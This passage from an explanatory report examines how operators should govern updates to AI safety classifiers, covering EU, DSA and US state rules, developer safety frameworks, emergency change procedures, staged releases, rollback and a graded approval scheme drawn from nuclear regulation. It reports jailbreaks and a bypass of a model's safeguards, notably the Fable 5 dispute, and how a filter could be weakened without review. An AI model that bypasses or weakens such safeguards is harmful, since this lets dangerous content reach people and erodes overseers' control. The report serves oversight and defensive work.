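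A filter can still come under the rules as part of a larger system. Suppose a diagnostic assistant passed its assessment with a filter that blocks dangerous advice about doses. Raising the filter's threshold could make the assistant less safe than the provider had shown, and might therefore be a substantial modification of the assistant. If a hospital made that change, it would become the provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original provider would have to give the hospital technical documentation, a list of known failure modes and access for testing.

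The European Union has also postponed these duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Providers of these older systems will therefore have a reason to describe each update as small.

The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that companies commonly try a new version on a random selection of users of a product already on sale, and that it is unclear how the exemption applies. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but there seems to be no equivalent for other systems. An operator comparing two versions of a filter on live traffic should not assume that the exemption applies.

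### A ban that depends on the safeguards

The July regulation also has a rule that directly affects content filters, whether or not they are high-risk. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will ban AI systems built to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It will also ban any system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

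The regulation's introduction lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Under it, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. A provider that loosens a filter, for example by raising its threshold, therefore needs evidence that the filter is still adequate. The regulation sets no maximum miss rate, so the provider would have to judge this for itself.

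How the ban applies to later changes is less certain. The stronger reading is that it covers them, because the safeguards must also correct reported misuse, and that correction can happen only after release. A provider that learns of a working bypass may therefore have a duty to change its classifier, and waiting for a long review could itself be a breach. A company could still argue that the ban doesn't cover a filter it weakened a year after release, because for providers the ban concerns placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the Act defines placing on the market as *first* making the system available.

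No authority has to approve a classifier change in advance. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, generally has sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act when the same company or group develops both the model and the system built on it. It also enforces the Act for AI systems inside very large online platforms. It can demand access to a system, order a company to keep all the documents needed to assess compliance, inspect its premises and impose fines. A company that had overwritten its old thresholds and test results would struggle to show that its filter was adequate on a given date.

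### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act puts separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that could cause harm on a large scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a company that signs sends the AI Office a Model Report, in which it explains why it considers the model's severe risks acceptable and describes its safety measures, which can include filters on inputs and outputs.

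The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. Examples include a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the earlier risk assessment was wrong. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it has a reasonable time to finish them. Companies also generally have to update the reports for their most capable models every six months, and each update includes a log of what changed and why.

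Switching off a biology classifier would clearly undermine an explanation that depended on it. A smaller change, such as a retraining that raises the miss rate from 5% to 7%, is harder to judge. If the company had told the AI Office that its filter misses no more than 6% of harmful requests, the company would have to update its report. If it had written only that it uses robust classifiers, neither the company nor the AI Office could tell whether the explanation still held. The rule about finishing the work before release is also written for changes to the model, so a company could argue that it has more time when only the filter changes.

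The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has studied how to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. One approach compares the old and new models' answers item by item, much like a count of regressions. Like any test of the model alone, a comparison run without the filter would find no difference if a company removed the filter and left the model unchanged.

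### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires social networks and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression. They must do this every year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how content moderation systems affect these risks.

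Replacing a moderation model across a whole platform looks like such a function. It is less clear that changing a threshold counts. One argument that it does is that Meta's decision in January 2025 to require much higher confidence before removing posts probably affected what users saw more than many new features do. But a platform could argue that a "function" means something new, and that a threshold is a setting of a function it has already assessed. If that argument is accepted, the largest changes in enforcement could escape review until the next annual assessment.

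The July regulation makes these assessments more important. For AI systems inside very large platforms, the European Union treats the Digital Services Act's risk assessments, protective measures and audits as the "first point of entry" for checking the system, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The Commission receives the risk assessments, and independent auditors check compliance every year. The platform publishes a version months later and may remove confidential material from it. This process lets outsiders examine a change after it is made but does not let anyone block it beforehand.

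### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own safety policy enforceable. Its central requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The framework must cover how the company applies safety measures and decides whether they are adequate for release.

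The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with a very large amount of computation, so a retrained classifier doesn't count. A company could therefore replace the classifier used with an unchanged model without having to publish a new report. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

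A classifier update could still break the law if it broke a promise in the company's framework. For example, a company that had promised to test its safeguards against expert attackers before every release would violate its framework if it skipped the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that fines run up to $1 million per violation, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies also have an incentive to be vague, because they are less likely to violate their frameworks if they promise nothing specific about their classifiers.

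New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on safety policies that large developers write and publish. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's general rule.

### What developers have promised

Much therefore depends on the companies' own policies. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that adopted the best governance practices among the twelve would have scored 75% in that category, so the low median isn't due to a lack of workable examples.

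Several of the weaknesses are relevant to change control. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a post similar to a chief risk officer. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions and don't make clear who can veto those decisions. Some companies had also weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible correction from a lowered standard. The researchers scored written commitments, which they acknowledge may not match what a company does in practice. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement.

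METR found that all twelve companies' policies covered deployment safeguards and updates to the policy itself. But updating the policy is separate from updating a classifier, and a company can retrain its classifier many times under one version of its policy.

ConductAtlas' *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks companies' terms, records a clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in July 2026. Under the clause, the company's classifiers "will be regularly updated" with data from monitoring, incident response, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and red-team testing. A later version of the policy, dated 14 August, may be worded differently. The clause addresses the risk that a classifier falls behind its attackers. It sets no limit on how much an update may raise the miss rate, so the company could keep this promise even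 if an update made its classifiers worse.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework could require a fresh review when significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model make the existing report on its safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. Loosening a biology filter for all users would plausibly need such a review, while weekly retraining probably would not. OpenAI's staff would have to judge the cases in between.

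The same version explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The announcement is a check that ordinary threshold changes lack. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against their competitors, standards across the industry could fall together.

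Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) relies on a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptably low. Once a model reaches a capability level that the company considers dangerous, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework also provides for later revisions to the safety case and the safeguards. A safety case could work well for classifier updates if it included the assumed miss rate, because staff could check each new version against that figure.

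The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse show what a re-assessment could involve. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then describes those safeguards and gathers evidence that they are sufficient. It also plans how it will assess them after release, including how often, what new information would prompt an extra assessment, and how it would respond if they no longer met the requirements. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough. The principles are voluntary. A developer could follow them by listing a new classifier version, a higher threshold or a published bypass as a reason to repeat the tests.

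That approach needs a measurable requirement at the start. Stelling and colleagues recommend "key control indicators", which measure whether a safeguard works and include a level it must reach once a model becomes dangerous enough. For a classifier, the required level could be a maximum miss rate against skilled attackers. The companies would first have to decide how much risk they will accept, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining that.

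## How can an urgent update be released safely and reversed?

People who have learned to bypass a safety classifier can keep doing so while the operator reviews and tests an update. But if the operator skips the review, the update may open another gap or block thousands of legitimate users.

Suppose abusers of the service in the worked example start sending 20 extra harmful messages a day in a new style, and the classifier scores these at 1 on average instead of 3. At a threshold of 2, it misses about 17 of the 20. If a fix takes 18 days, about 300 of them will get through.

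The quickest fix is to lower the threshold, but this does little against a new kind of misuse. Lowering it to 1.5 would stop only three more of the new messages a day and flag about 44,000 more harmless ones. Stopping 18 of the 20 daily would require a threshold of about −0.3, which would flag 61% of all harmless messages. A retrained classifier could learn to recognise the new style, but retraining takes longer and its effects on other messages are harder to predict.

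### Emergency changes in process plants

Chemical plants also face hazards that can't wait for a full review. A 2011 training course from Sandia, a US government laboratory, summarises a procedure for such cases that the Center for Chemical Process Safety published in 2008. The procedure defines an emergency change as one needed when the normal process would take so long that it could lead to an unacceptable safety hazard, a significant environmental or security incident, or an extreme economic loss.

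The company decides in advance how to handle emergency changes and who can authorise them. In an emergency, staff get at least verbal approval from line management, often the plant manager or a deputy, and record it. They tell everyone affected by the change, then put the change through the normal review as soon as possible.

An operator of a classifier could use the same procedure with few changes. It would need someone on call at all hours with the authority to approve a change. It would also need to inform the people affected, including human reviewers and any team that uses the classifier's scores. The operator should probably drop economic loss from the definition of an urgent change, because a company losing customers to false alarms could otherwise loosen a filter without a full review.

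The shortened procedure still requires thinking before acting. OSHA's rule has no exemption for emergencies, so the plant manager still has to address the five required matters before the change, even if only in a short phone call. *Emergency Modifications*, US bank regulators' software guidance, similarly allows abbreviated requests, evaluations and approvals, but advises testing the change first whenever possible. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines* recommends deciding which tasks must come before a change and which can follow, and setting a deadline, such as 90 days, for updating records. A team that retrains its classifier every week would need a much shorter deadline, because in 90 days it could make a dozen more changes before documenting the first.

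An emergency change also needs an end date. The Joint Research Centre's 2017 advice to inspectors of hazardous sites calls for a precise time limit on temporary changes and new approval for each extension. After a fixed number of extensions, the company must either document the change as permanent or restore the original condition. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Management of change* (2024) recommends limiting both the scope and duration of temporary and emergency changes.

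*Misuse of management of change* (2021), by Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, reports several cases in which companies used management of change procedures to justify departing from accepted safety documents without regard for the added risk. The regulator accepts temporary changes if the company puts equivalent or better controls in place for the duration. An operator that had to loosen a filter urgently could meet that standard by, for example, having people review the messages the filter now let through.

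### Deciding what is urgent

Staff need to know how serious a problem is before they can choose between the normal and emergency procedures. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The grade depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other criteria. Staff may raise the calculated grade but not lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

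The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June shows why a developer might want such a scale. Three days after the model launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because Amazon had reported a bypass. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Brown, 2026), the company objected that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the bypass would score at or near zero for added capability.

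An agreed scale for grading jailbreaks might have settled the argument sooner. But a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a commercial reason to grade them low, and the rule against lowering a grade doesn't help if the underlying scores were already too low. Anthropic has offered to share significant jailbreaks and its new safeguards with the government for independent testing, which would allow someone outside the company to dispute its grades.

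### Running the new version beside the old

Engineers can test a new version on live traffic through parallel running, often called shadow deployment. The system sends a copy of each request to the new version and records its decision, while the old version still decides what to block. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step in deployment. Parallel running can expose crashes, delays and shifts in the scores that a saved test set might miss.

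An experiment with software updates for robots and similar agents suggests that the extra step of parallel running is worthwhile. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that parallel running caught an average of 17 more cases per run in which an update departed from policy than isolated tests did. It also caught 8 cases of unstable retries, a fault that depended on live timing and that the isolated tests never detected. Safety classifiers are simpler systems, so the numbers may not carry over.

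The most useful results are the disagreements between the two versions. Suppose the engineers in the worked example retrain the classifier on the new style of message and run both versions for a day. The old version flags 22,800 messages and the new one 30,000, with 17,800 in common. The new version therefore adds 12,200 flags and drops 5,000.

Reviewers can read a sample of the added flags to see which legitimate requests the new version would block and whether it catches the new style. The dropped flags matter more for safety because they include every new miss. If reviewers read a random 300 of the 5,000 dropped flags and find nothing harmful, nearly 50 of the 5,000 could still be harmful, which is more than half of the 87 harmful messages the old version catches in a day. They would have to read about 2,250 and find nothing harmful to rule out five or more.

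Reviewers can find losses faster by starting with the messages that the old version scored highest. In this example, a message it scored at 3 is about 20 times as likely to be harmful as one it scored at 2. Reviewers would still need a random sample of the rest to estimate the total number of losses.

A parallel run can't fully test a classifier that reads the guarded model's answer as well as the prompt. When the old version blocks a prompt, the model never answers, so the new version has only the prompt to classify. A parallel run also can't show how attackers would respond to the new version, because they see only the old version's decisions.

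### Staged release and stop limits

In a staged release, also called a canary release, the new version starts making decisions for a small share of traffic. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on AI systems for businesses, gives the example of a 10% share, with an automatic return to the old version if measurements get worse. Operators should assign each account, not each request, to one version. Otherwise, a person whose request was blocked could repeat it until it reached the other version.

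This step soon reveals an excess of false alarms. Suppose the new version handles 1% of the traffic in the worked example, or about 2,500 messages in six hours. The old version would flag about 57 of them. If the new one flags 50% more, it will flag about 85, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The increase is visible without labeling any messages, and complaints will provide further evidence.

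An increase in misses would take far longer to detect. Only about one of the 100 ordinary harmful messages a day would fall within that 1%. If the new version's miss rate on them were double the old one's, the operator would need about 40 harmful messages, or about 40 days, to detect the change reliably, even if staff recognised every harmful message that got through. The evidence about misses therefore has to come mainly from saved attacks, the dropped flags and people trying to break the new version.

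Traffic can also change during the trial, especially while an attack is under way. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the comparison then uses shifting data, and that the same shift may have corrupted the new version's training. Comparing both versions over the same hours avoids the first problem but not the second, which might arise if engineers trained the fix on a hastily labelled burst of attacks.

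Stop limits are measured values, set in advance, at which staff halt the release. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes grading violations by severity before testing begins, so that the worst stop a candidate outright and lesser ones either block it or restrict it to a guarded configuration. A plan for the urgent fix in the worked example might look like this.

| Stage | Traffic the new version decides | Minimum time | Stop if |
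|---|---|---|---|
| Saved tests | None | 1 hour | Any known attack that the old version blocks gets through |
| Parallel running | None | 6 hours | Flags exceed the old version's by more than 50%, or reviewers find a serious harm among the dropped flags |
| First release | 1% | 6 hours | The flag rate exceeds the old version's by more than 50% |
| Wider release | 10% | 12 hours | The flag rate exceeds that limit in any major language |
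| Full release | 100% | Until the full review | Testers find a new way past the classifier that the old version would have blocked |

The plan takes about a day, during which the old version would miss about 17 of the new messages. An operator that can't accept that could run both versions and block whatever either one flags. In the example, this would produce 35,000 flags a day, 5,000 more than the new version alone, and use more computing power. But every message the old version blocks would stay blocked, so the reviewers could take longer to review the dropped flags.

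Setting the right limits is partly guesswork. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats the length of the comparison and the margin for reversal as settings to test by experiment. A team can replay past updates and count how many good and bad ones each limit would have stopped.

### Restoring the model and the threshold together

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues that a rollback should restore the whole previously deployed configuration, because a model may depend on particular data definitions and processing steps. For a safety classifier, a rollback should restore at least the model and its threshold together.

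In the worked example, the retrained classifier has a threshold of 1.5 and misses 10 of the 100 ordinary harmful messages a day. It replaced a version with a threshold of 2. If an engineer restores the old model but leaves the threshold at 1.5, false alarms rise to 66,800 a day, nearly three times their former level. If the engineer restores only the threshold, the retrained model misses 21 harmful messages a day. Storing each model and its threshold as a single named release makes both mistakes harder. If the classifier reads the activations of the model it guards, the release should also record which model that is.

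Rollbacks can fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, they succeeded in 78% of attempts on average when the robots' sensors were noisy, though there were only 12 attempts in each of five runs. When CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file in 2024, that didn't repair the machines that had already loaded it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to test rollback and monitoring before full deployment. An operator could rehearse by switching the 1% group back to the old version and checking that its decisions match those from before the trial.

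Most software updates can be safely reversed by restoring the previous version, but an urgent fix replaces a version that people have found a way past. Rolling back would reopen that gap, possibly after news of it had spread. The plan should therefore name a fallback that still covers the gap, such as the old classifier and threshold plus a temporary rule that sends the whole topic to a weaker model. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 covered the gap in a more extreme way, because nobody could use the bypass while the company prepared its fix.

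### Is it always safe to tighten a filter?

Tightening a classifier is certain not to let more harm through only if the new version still blocks everything the old one did. Lowering the threshold on the same model guarantees that, as does adding a second filter, provided the system keeps running normally. Retraining does not, because it can cause regressions even if the new version flags more messages overall. The fact that an update blocks more is therefore not enough reason to exempt it from review.

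The Sandia process safety course teaches that changes proposed as improvements need the same management as any other change. It cites the Chernobyl disaster, which began with an experiment meant to improve safety.

False alarms also do harm. In cybersecurity, a classifier that interrupts a defender repairing a vulnerable system can leave that system exposed for longer. Anthropic lists debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs and responding to incidents as benign work that its classifiers aren't meant to block, but it acknowledged that the classifier it retrained in June flags more routine coding and debugging.

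IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard oncology terms triggered Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would fall back to a weaker model. One researcher's experience doesn't disprove that figure, but an average across all users can stay low even if the filter stops nearly everything biologists ask. When Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August, it expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about lab results and symptoms, so the earlier version had evidently been catching many of them. Users still got an answer from another capable model, which did less harm than a refusal would have.

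Tightening the threshold can also overload the reviewers who check flags. In the worked example, lowering it from 2 to 1.5 nearly triples the daily flags. If reviewers can't keep up, urgent cases may wait behind thousands of false alarms.

The best argument for tightening first is that an operator can usually undo a false alarm but can't undo a catastrophe. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's very broad biology filter, and added that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

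How far the argument applies depends on the harm. Each day, the lower threshold in the worked example stops about nine more of the 100 ordinary harmful messages and produces 44,000 more false alarms, or about 4,800 for each extra message stopped. That may be justified if the messages could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be hard to defend for ordinary insults. Some false alarms also do irreversible harm, as when a filter delays help during a cyberattack or hides evidence of a war crime until public attention has moved on.

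The argument for tightening first also depends on the change being short-lived. Anthropic's original biology filter lasted 59 days, although the model was offline for 19 of them, and Meta kept its emergency thresholds for more than two months. A shortened review is easier to justify for a tightening that keeps every existing block and has an expiry date. When that date comes, someone has to confirm that the threat has gone or that a better classifier now covers it before the system restores the old threshold, because restoring it loosens the filter.

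Loosening a classifier should go through the slower procedure in almost every case, because the benefits appear within hours as complaints fall, while the harms may take weeks to detect. The main exception is when a fault blocks large amounts of legitimate traffic. The operator can then restore a previously approved pair of classifier and threshold instead of choosing a new setting.

### How quickly do developers retrain their classifiers?

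Developers seldom publish how long a fix takes. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass is unusually detailed, but it omits the date of Amazon's report and the length of the retraining. The government issued its order on 12 June and Anthropic announced the new classifier on 30 June, so the work after the order took at most 18 days. Access returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's success rate of over 99% for the new classifier covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on that technique or for the increase in false alarms. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The outside test helps, but without its results, readers can't tell how much the update improved the classifier or whether it made anything worse.

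Changes to what happens after a flag can be much faster. A day after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced that it would stop hiding its safeguard against the development of rival language models. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, the company said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could target one narrowly and ship it quickly with few false alarms, and called this "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

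Individual false alarms sometimes disappear quickly too. A writer at Understanding AI was switched to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?", but got a normal answer to the same question by the time the article came out. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter, or the classifier may have classified the question differently the second time. The general overhaul of the biology classifier didn't arrive until 7 August.

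Automated systems can retrain much more often. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a system that classifies attacks on websites and checks its accuracy every day against examples labelled by security analysts. If accuracy falls below 90%, the system trains new models on the updated examples and replaces the old ones with them. The paper's description of this process includes no approval step, parallel running or comparison with the old models. The next day's check includes examples that the new models were trained on, so it could show high accuracy even if they handled unfamiliar attacks worse than the old ones.

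## Which updates should need which approval and re-testing?

Retraining a classifier automatically every day with no approval step is quick, but it can make the classifier worse. Holding a meeting about every change would be so slow that staff would soon look for ways around it. American nuclear plants avoid both extremes under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule that separates the changes an operator may make alone from those that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve first.

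### When a nuclear operator may act alone

Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it can. The current rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as any addition, modification or removal that affects a design function, how staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. The definition therefore includes changes to the evidence that a barrier works, as well as changes to the barrier itself.

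The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, wrote guidance on applying the rule, and the regulator endorsed that guidance in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (NRC, 2000). In the final draft, NEI (2000) advises operators to screen each change first, asking, for example, whether it makes equipment less reliable, removes a backup or slows down a necessary action. In one example, a plant moves from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, so staff walk round it every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis assumed that they would find a broken pipe within four hours, so the new shifts need a full evaluation even though the equipment is unchanged. Cutting the number of people who read a classifier's flags would be the same kind of change.

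A change that doesn't pass the screening goes to a written evaluation against eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, the operator needs a licence amendment before making it. The right-hand column of the table adapts the criteria to classifiers and is not part of the rule.

| A nuclear operator needs approval if the change would | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Make a known accident more than minimally more frequent | More harmful content gets through |
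| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | The classifier crashes or times out more often |
| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | Each miss does more harm because the guarded model is more capable |
| Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | During an outage, content now passes unchecked |
| Make a different type of accident possible | Users can now send images, which the classifier can't read |
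| Make a malfunction with a different result possible | The classifier fails by scoring everything zero instead of returning an error |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The miss rate exceeds the operator's stated maximum, or someone changes that maximum |
| Depart from the method used in the safety analysis | New labelling rules or a new test set |

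NEI tells operators to judge each criterion separately, so they can't offset a more frequent accident by making its consequences milder. Operators keep the written evaluation and send the regulator a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

The rule was stricter before 1999, and an operator needed approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased" at all. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the commissioners that industry practice in some areas differed from what NRC staff expected. In Federal Register (1999), the NRC concluded that reading the old wording strictly had burdened the industry "with no clear safety benefits", and changed the wording to "more than a minimal increase".

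### How large is a minimal increase in misses?

The NRC left "minimal" as a qualitative standard. NEI supplies numerical criteria for operators who want to calculate, with a different criterion for each kind of harm. These criteria give very different answers in the worked example, where 16 of 100 harmful messages get through each day at a threshold of 2.

| Yardstick | What it limits at a nuclear plant | Most misses a day without approval | Highest threshold |
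|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% increase | How often an accident happens | 17.5 | 2.06 |
| A doubling | How likely equipment is to malfunction | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10% of the gap between the present value and the legal limit | Radiation dose in an accident | 17.8, if the limit is 35 | 2.08 |

An operator needs approval for a change that would raise a dose by more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit, even if the new dose stays under the limit. In one of NEI's examples, a change would raise the dose to control-room staff after an accident from 4 rem to 4.5, and the limit is 5. The operator needs approval because the increase of 0.5 rem is more than a tenth of the 1 rem gap. The NRC had rejected letting operators use up the whole gap without approval, because the rule is meant to let the regulator check the operator's review before a change goes ahead.

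A 10% increase in the miss rate is a better starting point than a doubling, although an operator might claim the doubling because a miss looks like an equipment malfunction. NEI rules out that argument for important systems. For example, doubling the chance that a plant's emergency power supply fails would probably make a total blackout more than 10% more frequent, so the stricter limit would apply. The harm that gets past a classifier also rises in proportion to its miss rate, even with other layers of defence. If the guarded model refuses nine in ten of the requests that the classifier misses, a rise from 16 misses a day to 24 means that 2.4 harmful requests a day succeed instead of 1.6, which is still about 50% more.

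However, the NRC's own advisory committee objected that the 10% used for doses "lacks sufficient justification", even though NRC staff and the industry agreed on it. For a classifier, 10% is a convention, and an operator could reasonably set the figure higher for insults and lower for weapons.

Two features of the nuclear rule would be dangerous to copy, and the first is its treatment of uncertainty. Under NEI's guidance, if a plant operator can't reasonably conclude that the frequency of an accident has changed, the change doesn't count as an increase. The plant must still meet detailed engineering standards, but a classifier's operator has no equivalent safeguard, and with 50 harmful test examples could almost never detect a 10% rise in misses. The classifier's operator should therefore have to show, with a non-inferiority test, that any rise is within the allowed margin. A 10% margin may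 be impractical for very accurate classifiers. At a miss rate of 1.3%, the test would need about 19,000 harmful examples, four times as many as a 20% margin would require.

The other is that nuclear operators compare each change with the plant as it now is, including earlier changes they made without approval. This risks bio-creep, in which small losses in performance, each acceptable on its own, add up over successive changes. FDA's comparison with the original device is meant to prevent this.

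### A graded scheme

Parts of the scheme below come from existing rules. The division between changes an operator may make alone and those needing outside agreement comes from 10 CFR 50.59, pre-approved plans and the fixed baseline from the FDA, and time limits and emergency approvals from process safety. The choice of approver for each kind of classifier change and all the numbers are inferences from those rules and from how classifiers behave. No law or company policy contains the full scheme, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

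The change control process has three levels of approver. The classifier team builds and runs the classifier. The safety owner is a manager outside that team who is accountable for harmful content the classifier misses. The review board consists of senior staff and an outside evaluator, who receives the acceptance criteria before testing starts.

| Change | Approver | Minimum re-verification | Release conditions |
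|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold move inside the pre-approved range | Team, with a second person checking the number | Count labelled examples that score between the old and new thresholds | Log the change; measure the range from the last setting the safety owner approved |
| Threshold move outside the range | Safety owner | The same count on fresh examples, by harm and language; known attacks | Staged release; review date |
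| Routine retraining under a fixed protocol | Safety owner for the protocol, team for each release | Non-inferiority against the latest and reference versions; known attacks; short red-team test | Parallel running, then staged release; no waivers |
| New architecture | Review board | All the retraining tests, plus failure tests, every use of the score and a full red-team test | Longer parallel running; old version ready to return |
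| Redefined harm | Safety owner and head of policy | Old and new versions, each scored under old and new rules | New baseline; notice to users |
| Replacement of the guarded model | Review board, as part of the model's release | Attacks on the model and classifier together; new limit on misses | Model waits until the classifier passes |
| Exemption or switching off | Safety owner for named users, review board for a general switch-off | Estimate of harmful traffic affected; check that nobody else gets through | Expiry date; logging stays on; substitute protection |
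| Emergency tightening | On-call manager | Proof that every existing block remains; quick check of the flag rate | Immediate; expires unless a full review renews it |

For harms where a single miss could contribute to mass casualties, each approval except the emergency one moves up a level.

The team can approve threshold changes within a narrow range itself because the scores stay the same, so staff can predict the effect. In the worked example, the range is 1.96 to 2.06 if misses and false alarms may each rise by no more than 10%. A move outside this range is a policy choice by the operator about how much harm to accept, and engineers who receive the complaints are badly placed to make it alone. The range applies to only one version of the classifier because retraining can shift the scores.

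The important decisions in routine retraining are about the protocol. A board that met every month to approve new weights would learn little beyond what the tests had already shown. The NRC is moving in a similar direction. In July 2026, it proposed to let operators adopt some new methods of analysis without prior approval if they use a validation programme that it has approved, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC would then review the process for establishing that models are credible, instead of reviewing each model. Its chairman expected the commission to consider a final rule around the turn of the year.

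A classifier with a new architecture can fail in new ways. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) warns that a digital device may differ from the digital device it replaces in behaviour, response time and failure modes. One of its examples of a potentially harmful change is replacing instant readings with averages over time, which is comparable to switching a classifier from scoring single messages to scoring whole conversations. It also warns of common-cause failure, in which one software fault disables several backups together. Two classifier stages trained on the same data could similarly share a blind spot. NEI lets operators skip the full evaluation for simple devices that they can test comprehensively, but this exception offers little help here because nobody can test a language classifier comprehensively.

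Redefining the harm changes how the classifier should be evaluated. When an operator rewrites its rules and retrains at the same time, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August 2026, it can score the old and new classifiers under both the old and new rules. Comparing the four results separates the effect of the new definition from the effect of the retraining.

A classifier can become inadequate without changing if the model it guards is replaced. If each miss does twice as much harm with the new model, the miss rate has to halve to keep total harm constant. In the worked example, that would mean lowering the threshold from 2 to about 1.6 and accepting about 56,000 false alarms a day instead of 22,750. The people approving the model's release need to know about the increase in false alarms before they decide.

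Exemptions use up the allowance quickly because the miss rate on exempt traffic is 100%. If exempt users send harmful messages at the same rate as other users, exempting 1.9% of traffic raises total misses by 10%. An exemption for vetted researchers may let through far less harm, but the operator needs evidence of that.

Emergency tightening gets the fastest route through approval and re-testing only because everything the classifier already blocks stays blocked. Retraining can undo some of those blocks, so an urgent retraining qualifies for this route only if the old version keeps running alongside the new one and anything either version flags is blocked.

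### A request to raise the threshold from 2.0 to 2.3

Suppose the team asks to raise the threshold in the worked example to 2.3. An engineer could do it in a minute by editing one number. False alarms would fall from about 22,750 a day to 10,700, and misses would rise from 16 to 24.

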